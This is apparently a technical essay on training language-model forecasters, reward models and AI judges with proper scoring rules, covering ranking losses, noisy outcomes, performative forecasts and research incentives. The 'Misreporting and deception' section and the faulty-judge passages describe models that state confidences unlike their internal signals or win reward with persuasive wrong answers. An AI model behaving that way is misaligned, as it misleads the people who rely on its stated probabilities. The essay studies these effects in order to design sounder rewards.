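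Such rankings favour extreme forecasts. The higher of two forecasts wins whenever the event happens, so a forecaster who believes the event is 70% likely should expect the higher one to win 70% of the time, whether the pair is 60% and 80% or 80% and 99%. Ranking by Brier score instead of distance would give the same order, because squaring the errors doesn't change which is smaller. The Brier reward's properness depends on the sizes of the errors, which a ranking discards.

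If a model's belief is 70%, reports of 60% and 80% have the same expected Brier reward. Yet if DPO, with the paper's settings, fitted the preferences between these two reports perfectly, the odds of the model choosing 80% over 60% would rise almost 5,000-fold. Actual training falls well short of a perfect fit, because each question supplies only one pair and the model is trained on it just a few times.

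The forecasts nevertheless improved. One model's Brier score fell from 0.221 to 0.200 and the other's from 0.212 to 0.197, while control models trained on randomly ranked pairs scored 0.214 and 0.212. Very good and very bad scores also became more common. For the first model, the share of forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05 rose from 21% to 36%, and the share above 0.5 rose from 7.3% to 8.9%.

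A push toward extremes would produce this pattern, but so could a model that had learned to judge evidence better. A lower average score doesn't rule out the push, because a model that starts out too close to 50% benefits from moving outward until it reaches its belief, and the rankings still reward moving past that point.

### The same incentive, different forecasters

Training can also produce different forecasters from rewards that have the same best report. In 2026, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, with five strictly proper rewards, using the same data, the same settings and GRPO without division each time. The table gives results on 965 test questions.

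| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| None | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 663 |

All five trained models beat the untrained one, but training with Beta(8,8) left most of the calibration error. This reward puts nearly all its stakes on bets priced near 50%. A forecaster who believes 5% but reports 10% loses only about a thousandth as much as under a Brier reward with the same total stakes. Since only 27% of the training events happened, many honest forecasts must have been low. Those forecasts still maximize the expected reward under Beta(8,8), but by so little that a short training run may barely move the model toward them. This is a plausible explanation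 for the poor calibration, though the experiment did not test it.

The main comparison used only one training run per reward, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each. The models trained with the Brier reward had Brier scores between 0.1635 and 0.1682, a wider range than that of the top four rewards in the table. On average, the log reward gave a slightly better Brier score than the Brier reward (0.1651 against 0.1662) and a lower calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), although one of its three runs had a calibration error of 0.063.

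Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to separate information (how closely forecasts follow the outcomes) from noise (variation unrelated to the outcomes). In the repeated runs, models trained with the Brier reward still had more information, and those trained with the log reward still had less noise. If this holds for other models, a developer who averages many forecasts might prefer the Brier reward, because averaging reduces noise. All five runs used the same settings, so each reward might do better with settings chosen for it.

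### When one outcome is too noisy

Even when updates move the model toward honesty on average, the update from a single outcome can move it away. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a forecaster to do its own searching, uses the Brier reward partly because its limited range keeps updates from varying too much.

Levy repeated the mathematics experiment from the opening section with more random seeds. In that experiment, random results of 0 or 100 replaced the exact answers. The models trained on random results answered correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 75% for a model trained on exact answers and 67.5% for one rewarded only for formatting. Training on random results therefore usually did more harm than good. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, they ended up predicting 50% for every question.

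In a note added in October 2026, Levy says these experiments used GRPO with division, which weakens their conclusions about training on outcomes. Ye et al. and Turtel et al. trained models that improved using outcomes alone, so noise doesn't always prevent learning.

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate, at each point in an American football game, the chance that the team with the ball would win. Rewarding each forecast with the Brier score for the final result made calibration worse. They attribute this to the noise in individual results and to training updates that made the model's written reasoning incoherent.

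As a remedy, they replaced the final result with the historical win rate in similar game situations. They also kept training updates away from the reasoning, either by asking for a probability alone or by applying updates only to the final number. When asked for a probability without reasoning, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market.

The new target preserves honest reporting only if its expected value, given what the model knows, equals the model's belief. If the reward is −(p − r)², where p is the report and r is the target, the best report is the model's expectation of r. When r is the game's result, that expectation is the model's belief. A historical average over n comparable games has only about 1/n of the variance of a single result, but its expected value may differ from the belief. Suppose teams in a similar position have won 70% of the time, but the model believes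 the chance is 60% because it knows the quarterback has just been hurt. If the historical rate ignores injuries, the model's best report is still 70%.

The results of Singh and colleagues fit this concern. Their model had the same Brier score as a simple statistical estimator that used the same inputs, and they attribute the market's small remaining lead to live information from the game.

Training on market prices involves a similar compromise. Xu and colleagues describe it as accepting more bias in return for less variance, since a price is steadier than an outcome but can reflect thin trading or traders copying one another. Levy found that small models trained on Polymarket prices matched those prices more closely than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This shows that the small models learned to predict the market, which is the same as honest forecasting only if the market price is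 the right probability given the model's information.

### A reward that looks improper but is not

The way a reward enters training can also make an apparently improper reward elicit honest probabilities. Suppose a model assigns an internal probability to each option in a list. Training samples one option and gives a reward of c − p, where c is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gave it. If the model instead wrote p as a stated confidence, its expected reward would be q − p, where q is the probability that the option is right, and the best report would always be zero.

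Here, though, p is the probability that the model picks the option, and the training program treats the p in the reward as a fixed number. The updates change only how often the model picks each option. Suppose "yes" has a 70% probability given the evidence.

| Current probability of "yes" | Average reward for picking "yes" | Average reward for picking "no" | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
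| 50% | +0.2 | −0.2 | Raises "yes" |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | None |
| 90% | −0.2 | +0.2 | Lowers "yes" |

Training therefore stops when p equals the belief q. The average update is the sum over options of (q − p) times the gradient of p, which is the direction in which the model must change to raise that option's probability. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that this is half the update from minimising the Brier score directly. By contrast, *SanSi* (2026) explains that rewarding only c leads the model to put all the probability on the most likely option.

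The optimum depends on the program treating the p inside the reward as a fixed number. If the program also adjusted the model to change that p, the optimum for a belief of 70% would be 60%. The numerical check described earlier would give the wrong result for this reward because it assumes that the model chooses p as a report. A designer has to calculate the average update instead.

The c − p reward is useful when the only feedback is whether the chosen option was right. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of sending a message to one department, which shows whether that department was the right one but, if it wasn't, not which department was. If the right answer is already known, training directly on the Brier score has the same optimum without the sampling noise.

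The experimental results are mixed. In three runs of *SanSi*, c − p gave calibration errors of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026), models trained with this reward or one of several alternatives had average calibration errors 0.031 to 0.127 higher on unfamiliar kinds of question than a model with supervised training only. That comparison relied on a single supervised run.

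### Penalties for moving away from the original model

Many training programs subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the model's outputs become less like those of a reference model, usually the model before training. Turtel and colleagues left the penalty out in 2026 because it trades forecast quality against similarity to the reference. Ye and colleagues set it to zero in their training.

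Suppose, as a simplification, that the penalty for departing from the original model applies only to the reported probability, and that the original model's reports form a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the trained model's belief is 70%, a Brier reward with a penalty weight of 0.005 is highest on average when its reports centre on 66%. With a weight of 0.02, they centre on 60%. Because the penalty pulls forecasts toward the original model's reports, it can limit overconfidence or preserve it. In practice the penalty applies to all the text the model writes, which makes its effect on the probability harder to predict.

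### Forecasts that change what they predict

Strict properness assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study the case where it does. They write f(p) for the probability of the event after the forecaster reports p. An honest report is then a fixed point, meaning that f(p) = p.

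Suppose each 10-point rise in a forecast makes the event 2 points more likely, and 70% is the only fixed point, meaning the only forecast that matches the event's resulting probability. Under the Brier reward, the report with the highest expected reward is about 77%, which gives the event a 71% chance. The forecaster accepts a small penalty for inaccuracy because the higher report makes the outcome less uncertain, and honest forecasts of less uncertain events score better.

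Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has cases like this, even when only one report is honest. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best report is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the scale. In their simulations with the Brier score, errors often exceeded 5 to 10 percentage points.

Their example of a bank run shows how harmful this could be. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. Given the reader response they assume, 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest forecasts. Reports of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier reward of −0.09. But a report of 100% has the highest expected reward, −0.054, because it raises the chance of a run to 94.6%.

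For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a designer can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point if the forecast's influence is limited. At an optimum between 0% and 100%, the error is the forecast's influence times the slope of the bowl G, divided by its curvature. For G(q) = e^(kq), the slope divided by the curvature is 1/k, so a large k makes the error small. With k = 20 and the influence in the 70% example, the error would be 1 point instead of 5. But the stakes near 100% would be almost 500 million times those near 0%, so training would give almost no signal about low probabilities. For events with more than two outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

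Most of the training described here avoids the problem because it uses past events, which the model's forecasts can't change. Training on live events is riskier if people see and act on the forecasts.

The training method also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a model can settle on an honest report if developers repeatedly retrain it to match the outcomes that followed its last forecasts, because each round takes those outcomes as fixed. But which honest report it reaches can depend on its first forecast. In the bank example, a model that starts by forecasting 55% would end up at 10%, while one that starts at 65% would end up at 90%.

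## Do the same tests apply to reward models and AI judges?

The same tests apply to reward models and AI judges, which developers train to score other models' text. They need these models because much of what language models write, such as a summary or a proof, can't be checked against a later outcome the way a forecast of consumer prices can. A reward model gives the text a number, while an AI judge is a language model that reads it and writes a verdict. Both are forecasters themselves, since they predict which answer people will prefer or whether an answer is right. Both can also supply the score that trains another model, and their mistakes then change which report earns that model the best score.

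### Preferences and the log score

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers, using the 1952 Bradley-Terry model. The reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A's score exceeds answer B's by d, the implied probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−d). That is 50% when d is 0, 73% when d is 1 and 88% when d is 2.

Reward models are usually trained to minimize the negative log of the probability their scores imply for the answer the annotator chose. This loss is the log score, so it is strictly proper for any one pair of answers. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the expected loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which implies a 70% probability that an annotator prefers A.

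The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a single score doesn't correspond to a probability. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) put single scores from a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs through the formula above. The formula gave 90% where the true rate of correct answers was 47%. The same model did well at comparing two answers, the task it was trained for. On RM-Bench, a test made of answer pairs, it had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.079, against 0.160 for Agnihotri and Kapoor's own judge, after every method had used 100 labelled examples to rescale its probabilities.

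Scores also force preferences to be consistent, a limitation that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. The expected loss for each pair is still lowest at the true 70%, but no three scores can give 70% for all three pairs at once. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which implies 50% for every pair.

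### Margins and smoothed labels

The same guide suggests a margin loss, which requires a minimum gap between the preferred and rejected answers. A designer can build this loss in two ways, which give very different results.

The softer version subtracts a margin from the gap inside the log loss. With a margin of 1 and a real preference of 70%, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.43, which implies a preference of 81%. The distortion is one-to-one, so anyone who knows the margin can recover the real preference from the scores. For a margin of 1, if the scores imply odds of u, the real odds are (1 + u/e)/(1 + 1/(eu)).

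In the harder version, the loss is 1 − d when the gap d is below 1 and zero when it is above. If more than half of people, but not all, prefer A, the best gap is exactly 1. A 51% preference and a 99% preference therefore produce the same gap, which implies a 73% preference, and no formula can recover the original percentage from it.

Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme values, such as 0.9 and 0.1. With those values, the best implied probability is 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the real preference. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8 recovers q.

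| Real preference for A | Plain loss | Margin of 1 inside the log loss | Minimum gap of 1 | Labels smoothed by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 73% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 73% | 82% |

Random labelling errors have the same effect as smoothing, so smoothing doesn't correct for them. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) derive the formula in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, for a checker that reverses each result with a fixed probability. If annotators pick the wrong button 10% of the time, a 70% preference shows up as 66% in the data, and smoothing by 0.1 lowers it to 63%.

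### When comparisons stand in for outcomes

A loss is proper for a particular event, and for the Bradley-Terry loss that event is winning a comparison. Developers sometimes use comparisons to teach a model how often things happen, which is different from how often an answer wins a comparison.

Suppose a ball is equally likely to land on the left or the right, and never lands in the middle. A judge sees two candidate outcomes and picks the one closer to where the ball landed. "Middle" beats "left" whenever the ball lands on the right, and beats "right" whenever it lands on the left. All three candidates win half their comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry optimum gives each a probability of one third, even though "middle" never occurs.

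Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. Their model read a description of a robot pushing a cube and gave probabilities for 12 outcomes. On new layouts, its error for hazardous outcomes was initially only 2.4 percentage points. After training on truthful comparisons of the kind just described, the model moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulated variants of the push. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule put at most 1.4 points on those outcomes.

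The distorted model rejected safe pushes under a safety threshold chosen before this training. Much of the resulting loss of utility came from four physically impossible outcomes, and without them the average loss fell below one point. The experiment covers one simulated task and one small model, but the optimum that explains the result doesn't depend on the model.

### Judges that state a confidence

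The most common way to train a judge is to give it a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the reference label and 0 otherwise, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026). This reward favours the verdict the judge considers more likely, whether it is 51% or 99% sure. Any confidence the judge states alongside its verdict doesn't affect the reward.

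AI judges' confidence is often a poor guide to whether their verdicts are correct. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report in *VERDI* that models assign their verdicts probabilities above 0.999 when they answer in a structured format. In three of the models tested, those probabilities were higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train judges to state the probability that people would prefer the second of two answers. They use either the Brier reward or a log reward that limits reports to between 0.001 and 0.999. They prove that the best report under either reward is the true share of people who prefer the second answer, within the log reward's limits. An unreadable report earns no more than the worst readable one, so a judge can't gain by giving one.

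| Judge and measure | Untrained, reasoning first | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, squared error against the preference share | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.093 |
| Gemma-2-9B, calibration error | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.114 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, squared error against the preference share | 0.157 | 0.089 | 0.119 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, calibration error | 0.169 | 0.102 | 0.147 |

Both rewards brought the judges closer to the preference shares. Calibration improved for Qwen but not for Gemma, so a proper reward did not guarantee better calibration.

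Other published rewards score ratings. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives two helpfulness scores and a ranking. It earns 4 points for ranking the right answer first and loses points for rating errors under a Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones. The paper calls this penalty "calibration", but it elicits a rating somewhere between the median and the mean of the judge's beliefs about the correct rating, not a probability. The two terms can also conflict when one answer is probably slightly better but might be much worse. The bonus then favours ranking that answer first, while the penalty may favour rating the other one higher.

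Two other choices in that reward are sound. An unreadable verdict loses 8 points, while a readable one can't score below −6 before a final adjustment across the batch. The developers also subtract the group's average without dividing by its standard deviation. In 78% of groups every sampled verdict picks the same side, and dividing would magnify the tiny differences that remain.

### A proper formula with a faulty judge

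Li and colleagues got their labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model prompted to answer as various invented people. Their judges therefore scored best by reporting the share of Gemini's characters who would prefer an answer. Whenever a model provides the outcome, the Brier reward remains strictly proper, but for the probability that that model approves of the answer.

Suppose a judge approves 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is 70% confident in its answer should expect approval with probability 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 72.5%, so its best report is 72.5%. If it is 10% confident, its best report is 27.5%, and if it is 95% confident, about 91%. Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can recover the model's belief by subtracting 0.2 from the report and dividing by 0.75.

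The damage is greater if the model can choose answers on which the judge errs more. Suppose it has a plain answer with a 60% chance of being right and a persuasive one with a 30% chance, and the judge approves persuasive wrong answers 60% of the time. The judge then approves the plain answer with probability 65% and the persuasive one with probability 70.5%. Under the reward that adds a correctness bonus to the Brier score, the highest average reward for an answer is the square of its approval probability, so the model does best by giving the persuasive answer with 70.5% confidence. A reader who takes that number as the chance of being right is off by about 40 percentage points.

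If the error rates are known and the same for every answer, a designer can repair the reward instead of the report. Liu and Chen (2018) give the formula in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*. For the first judge above, with S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) as the ordinary scores for a right and a wrong answer, the repaired score is

- (0.8 × S(p, 1) − 0.05 × S(p, 0))/0.75 if the judge approves
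- (0.95 × S(p, 0) − 0.2 × S(p, 1))/0.75 if it does not.

Averaged over the judge's errors, this score equals the one the true outcome would have given, so honest reporting is again optimal. But the score is noisier, because the difference between its two possible values grows by a factor of 1/0.75, or 1.33. For a judge that errs 30% of the time in each direction, the factor is 2.5.

Liu and Chen also show how to estimate raters' error rates without knowing any true outcomes. Their method uses how often two and three raters agree, and requires knowing only whether "yes" or "no" is more often the true answer. It assumes that raters err independently of one another, given the true answer. AI judges trained on similar data may well share mistakes, and the method would then count their shared errors as accuracy.

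Accuracy is much less sensitive to a faulty judge than stated confidence is. Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of answers. With reversals 20% of the time, the model's average test score stayed within one point of the 89% it reached with clean results, though the uncertainty was more than one point. At this rate, a good program still earns more reward on average than a bad one, but by a smaller margin. If the model were instead rewarded for its stated confidence, the same rate of reversals would mean that a model with 90% confidence scores best by reporting 74%.

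Errors that depend on the answer do more harm. When the researchers replaced the tests with a small AI judge, the best score was 70%, compared with 87% for a larger judge and 90% for the real tests. These were single runs. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Judging the Judges* that the scores of the trained models varied substantially when only the judge changed.

### Paying the judge's probability directly

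A designer can also leave out the stated confidence and set the reward for each answer to the judge's probability that it is right. If that probability is correct for every answer, the average reward is the same as with an answer key, so the same answers are best.

Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. A judge might assign an 80% chance of being right both to careful answers that are right 95% of the time and to glib ones that are right 65% of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, the judge is perfectly calibrated, yet it rewards the model it trains equally for both. If training makes glib answers more common, the judge also becomes overconfident.

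Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this kind of reward. Their judge has 26 billion parameters and gives probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" without writing any text. They averaged its outputs over both orders of the options and fitted two calibration parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100 steps, changing only the reward between runs.

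| Reward | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Coin flips | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The coin-flip control matters because other researchers have found that some models improve even with random rewards. Here random rewards made no clear difference, so the judge's reward caused the gain. The answer key shows how much a perfect checker would have achieved, and the calibrated judge matched that result without seeing any reference answers.

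The experiment doesn't show that better calibration caused the gain. The better-calibrated judge had about half the ordinary judge's calibration error on the model's own answers (0.074 against 0.141), but the 1.3-point difference in accuracy between the two trained models could be chance. There is also reason to expect a small effect, because the training subtracts each group's average reward, so overrating every answer to a question by the same amount doesn't change the updates.

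The researchers also trained the model on only the 1,758 training problems that it mostly failed. A version of the reward that gave partial credit for correct steps raised accuracy on the 500 test problems to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when the reward came from the answer key, though this gap too could be chance. The judge was overconfident on the hard training problems, giving answers an average 28% probability of being right when only 17% were. The researchers did only one training run per reward, all in mathematics, and the judge comes from their own company.

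### Text that a reader turns into a forecast

Earlier work applied proper scores to whole paragraphs. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model write a paragraph on a topic that included phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A simulated reader then used only the paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the true answer.

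The simulated reader listed the possible answers and gave each a probability separately, so the total could exceed 100%. Text that led the reader to give every listed answer 100% would then maximise the log reward alone. The researchers subtracted a penalty of λ times the gap between the total and 1, and proved that the result is strictly proper whenever λ is above 1. They used λ = 5. Multiplying probabilities that total 1 by a factor Z above 1 adds log Z to the log reward and λ(Z − 1) to the penalty, and log Z is never more than Z − 1. With λ = 0.5, doubling the probabilities would increase the overall reward, so beliefs of 50%, 30% and 20% would lead to best forecasts of 100%, 60% and 40%.

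The theorem applies to the forecast the reader forms from the text, not to the text itself. If the simulated reader treats "90%" as 80%, a model that believes 80% scores best by writing "90%". The text therefore conveys the model's belief accurately only to readers who interpret it as the simulated reader does.

With human readers told to ignore what they already knew, the calibration error on trivia questions was 0.116. The error was 0.404 for a model trained only to be factual, though accuracy was almost the same. The method also carried over to biographies, a task not used in training, though the error there was still 0.266.

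Later work has mostly moved from whole paragraphs to single answers or claims. The reward for an answer plus a confidence came in 2025, as did *ConfTuner*, which computes the probability a model gives to each confidence level from 0 to 100 and trains the model with a loss based on the Brier score. For long texts, *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues that Brier rewards in GRPO give a weak and brittle signal because a single reward covers many claims. It instead trains on pairs of texts that make the same claims with different confidences. Another model first corrects the confidences in one text of each pair. This separates confidence from content, but the probabilities the model learns depend on how good the corrections are.

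### Misreporting and deception

A model can misreport because training rewarded it for doing so, without any aim to mislead. It deceives deliberately only if it represents one probability as correct and states another in order to give someone a false belief.

Experiments provide good evidence that the reward can cause misreports. Shi and colleagues calculated the Bradley-Terry optimum before training, and it predicted where the model ended up. Changing the loss while keeping the same comparisons removed the distortion. Bereket and Leskovec's evidence is as clear. On made-up questions with known rates, removing one division from the training algorithm brought reports of 99% back to those rates.

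Other studies find that models contain information that is missing from their reports. On one benchmark in *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a signal read from inside the judges scored 0.82 at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, while the judges' confidence in their verdicts scored 0.43. Chance is 0.5. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that simple formulas fitted to a judge's internal activity were better calibrated than the judge's stated confidence.

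A gap between a judge's internal signals and its reports is necessary for deception but doesn't establish it, because training a judge only to match verdicts doesn't reward it for making the two agree. None of these experiments tests for an intention to mislead. Such a test would have to hold the question and evidence fixed and vary who reads the forecast, or whether anyone can check it. If the misreport appeared only when it would produce a useful false belief, the reward formula alone would no longer explain it.

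## How can a designer discourage trivial forecasts without rewarding misreports?

A forecaster that always reports the base rate may know more than it reports, or it may not have looked for evidence. If it knows more, a strictly proper reward already gives it a lower expected reward for withholding that knowledge. If it has not looked, the base rate is its honest belief, and a patch that pushes its report away from the base rate only makes the report less honest. A designer can instead increase the reward that research earns, make the desired adjustment in the scoring program rather than in the report, or choose different questions.

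### What research is worth

Suppose a forecaster believes that prices have a 20% chance of rising by 4%, and that reading one more article would move this belief to 5% or 35%, with equal probability. If it reports honestly, its expected Brier reward is −0.16 at a belief of 20%, −0.0475 at 5% and −0.2275 at 35%. Reading the article therefore raises the expected reward from −0.16 to −0.1375, a gain of 0.0225.

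For any proper score, let G be the expected score from honestly reporting a belief. The expected gain from research is the average of G over the possible later beliefs, minus G at the present belief. Because G is convex, the gain is never negative. Dawid and Musio add that under a strictly proper score, the gain is zero only if the research has no bearing on the outcome. Under the Brier reward, the gain equals the variance of the later beliefs.

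When research carries no penalty, a model therefore does best to keep researching while useful information remains. But if each search carries a penalty of 0.03, the model does better to skip the article and report 20%, which is both trivial and honest.

A designer could reward each search directly. This bonus doesn't depend on the reported probability, so it doesn't change which report is best, but it rewards a useless search as much as a useful one. The model in *Do Your Own Research*, trained with the Brier reward, improved its forecasts while its search attempts per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25, partly because it stopped repeating queries that had returned nothing. A bonus per search would have worked against that reduction.

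### Putting the stakes where the forecaster starts

Changing to a different proper score can increase the expected gain in reward from reading the same article. The gain depends on how sharply G curves between the present belief and the later ones, and the curvature at each price t is the stake w(t) in Schervish's bets. In the beta family, from which Turtel and colleagues took two of their rewards, the stake is proportional to t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1). Setting both parameters to 1 makes the stakes equal, which gives the Brier reward. Beta(2,8) has its largest stakes near 12.5% and Beta(8,8) near 50%.

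Any score can make research more valuable by increasing the size of its rewards, so the next table scales each one. After scaling, the highest and lowest possible rewards for either outcome differ by at most 1.

| Score | Gain when 20% becomes 5% or 35% | Gain when 50% becomes 35% or 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Log, with reports clipped at 0.1% and 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.040 | 0.005 |
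| Beta(8,8) | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Kink at 20% | 0.094 | 0 |
| Kink at 50% | 0 | 0.150 |

The last two rows come from *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), in which Li, Hartline and colleagues look for the bounded score that gives the strongest incentive to a forecaster deciding whether to do a single piece of research. The best score has a V-shaped G, with its tip at the forecaster's belief before the research. For a starting belief of 20%, the score is 1 for any report above 20% if the event happens, 0.25 for any report below 20% if it doesn't, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster whose belief stays at 20% expects 0.2 from a report on either side. One whose belief rises to 35% expects 0.35 from a high report, and one whose belief falls to 5% expects about 0.24 from a low report. In Schervish's terms, the designer has put the whole stake on a single ticket priced at 20%.

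To build this score, the designer needs to know only the starting belief, not what the research might reveal. But if the designer gets the starting belief wrong, research may never move the forecaster's belief across the kink. Such research earns nothing, as the zeros in the table show.

A kinked score is also only weakly proper, since it gives a report of 21% the same score as one of 99%. Mixing in a little of any strictly proper score fixes this, as Li and colleagues point out. A mixture of nine tenths kinked score and one tenth Brier score keeps the value of the article at 0.087. But a five-point misreport on the correct side of the kink then lowers the expected reward by only 0.00025, a tenth of the reduction under the plain Brier reward. That penalty is enough for the theorem but may be too small for training, given how much calibration error remained after training with Beta(8,8). And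 when all the sampled forecasts fall on the same side of 20%, only the small Brier part provides a training signal.

The designer might take the starting belief from the base rate or from a frozen copy of the model that forecasts without searching. A market price hidden from the forecaster is a poor choice. If the market already reflects everything the forecaster knows, a ticket at that price has an expected profit of zero, so every report has the same expected reward.

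The Brier reward is a sensible default when the designer has no good estimate of the starting belief. Li and colleagues prove that where the ideal kinked score would give a gain of c, the Brier reward gives at least c². This guarantee is weak when c is small, but any other single score chosen without knowing the starting belief also has a guarantee that shrinks with the square of c.

Averaging scores over many questions can further weaken the incentive to do research. Suppose one piece of research covers ten yes/no questions, each starting at 50%, and has a 10% chance of settling each of them. With a kinked score on every question, the research raises the expected average score by 0.05. If the forecaster instead chooses one question after the research and the designer scores only that one, the expected gain is 0.33, because the research has a 65% chance of settling at least one question.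 The other nine forecasts then don't affect the score, so rewarding honesty on them requires a separate strictly proper term. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) warns that limiting a sum of proper scores to between zero and a fixed budget can make it improper.

### How much research a forecaster buys

Research usually comes in many small steps, which *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) models as flips of a biased coin. An expert can flip the coin as often as they like, at a cost of c per flip, before forecasting its next toss. *Will it Rain Tomorrow?* (Noarov, 2020) retells this as an umbrella company hiring a forecaster who can run simulations of tomorrow's weather. The forecaster starts by treating every chance of rain as equally likely. After n simulations, h of them with rain, the forecaster believes the chance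 of rain is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

If the true chance of rain is p, one more run after the first n raises the expected reward by about p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2n²), where G″ is the curvature of the bowl. The forecaster stops when this falls below c, which happens after about

√(p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2c)) runs.

To compare scores fairly, Neyman and colleagues rescale each one so that a report of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecaster earns 1 on average. If each run lowers the forecaster's net reward by 0.001, the formula gives about 55 runs under the Brier reward when the chance of rain is 50%, but only 33 when it is 10%. Under the log reward, it gives about 51 runs for either chance. The log reward therefore encourages more research about unlikely events, while the Brier reward encourages slightly more about events with a 50% chance.

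The forecaster's average error is proportional to the fourth root of c when c is small. Making the payments 16 times larger, or research 16 times cheaper, therefore only halves the error. The choice among standard scores makes a fairly small difference. Compared with the best possible score, the average error is about 3% higher under the log reward, 10% higher under the Brier reward and 17% higher under the spherical reward.

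This ranking changes if the designer cares mainly about large errors. The Brier reward then overtakes the log reward, and eventually the spherical reward does too. To minimise the largest typical error across all probabilities, the designer should make the stakes proportional to p(1 − p), which is Beta(2,2) in the beta family. The typical error is then the same at every probability, but the forecaster has little reason to distinguish 98% from 99%.

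These results assume a forecaster that weighs the effort of each step against its expected gain. A language model has to learn from noisy rewards which research is worthwhile. In the earlier example, reading the article raises the Brier reward by 0.0225 on average, but that gain has a standard deviation of about 0.11 on a single question. The average gain reaches twice its standard error only after roughly a hundred such questions.

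### Letting the scoring program exaggerate

A designer can repair an improper score by a method that Brehmer and Gneiting call properization. The scoring program treats the forecaster's report as its belief, works out which report would have the best expected score for that belief under the improper rule, and gives the forecaster the score for that report. Because the program already makes any exaggeration that the improper rule rewards, an honest forecaster gets the best expected score available for its belief and can't gain by misreporting.

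The method also works for decision problems. Dawid and Musio explain that almost any decision problem becomes a proper score if a program makes the best decision for the reported belief.

Take the earlier boldness bonus of 0.2 times the report's distance from 50%, added to the Brier reward. It makes 80% the best report for a belief of 70%, so under the repaired score a forecaster who reports 70% receives the payment for 80%. When we write out that payment for any report p between 50% and 90%, most of the terms cancel:

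−(p + 0.1 − y)² + 0.2(p + 0.1 − 0.5) = −(p − y)² + 0.2y − 0.09.

Between 10% and 50%, the reward is the same except that the 0.2 is added when the event does *not* happen. The repaired reward is therefore the Brier reward plus 0.2 for being on the right side of 50%, minus a constant. Properization has replaced a bonus that distorts every forecast with the bonus for correct calls, which does not reward misreporting.

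It has also removed the deterrent to trivial forecasts that the designer wanted. A forecaster that believes 50% can now report it without losing reward, but so can one that reports 50% because it has done no research.

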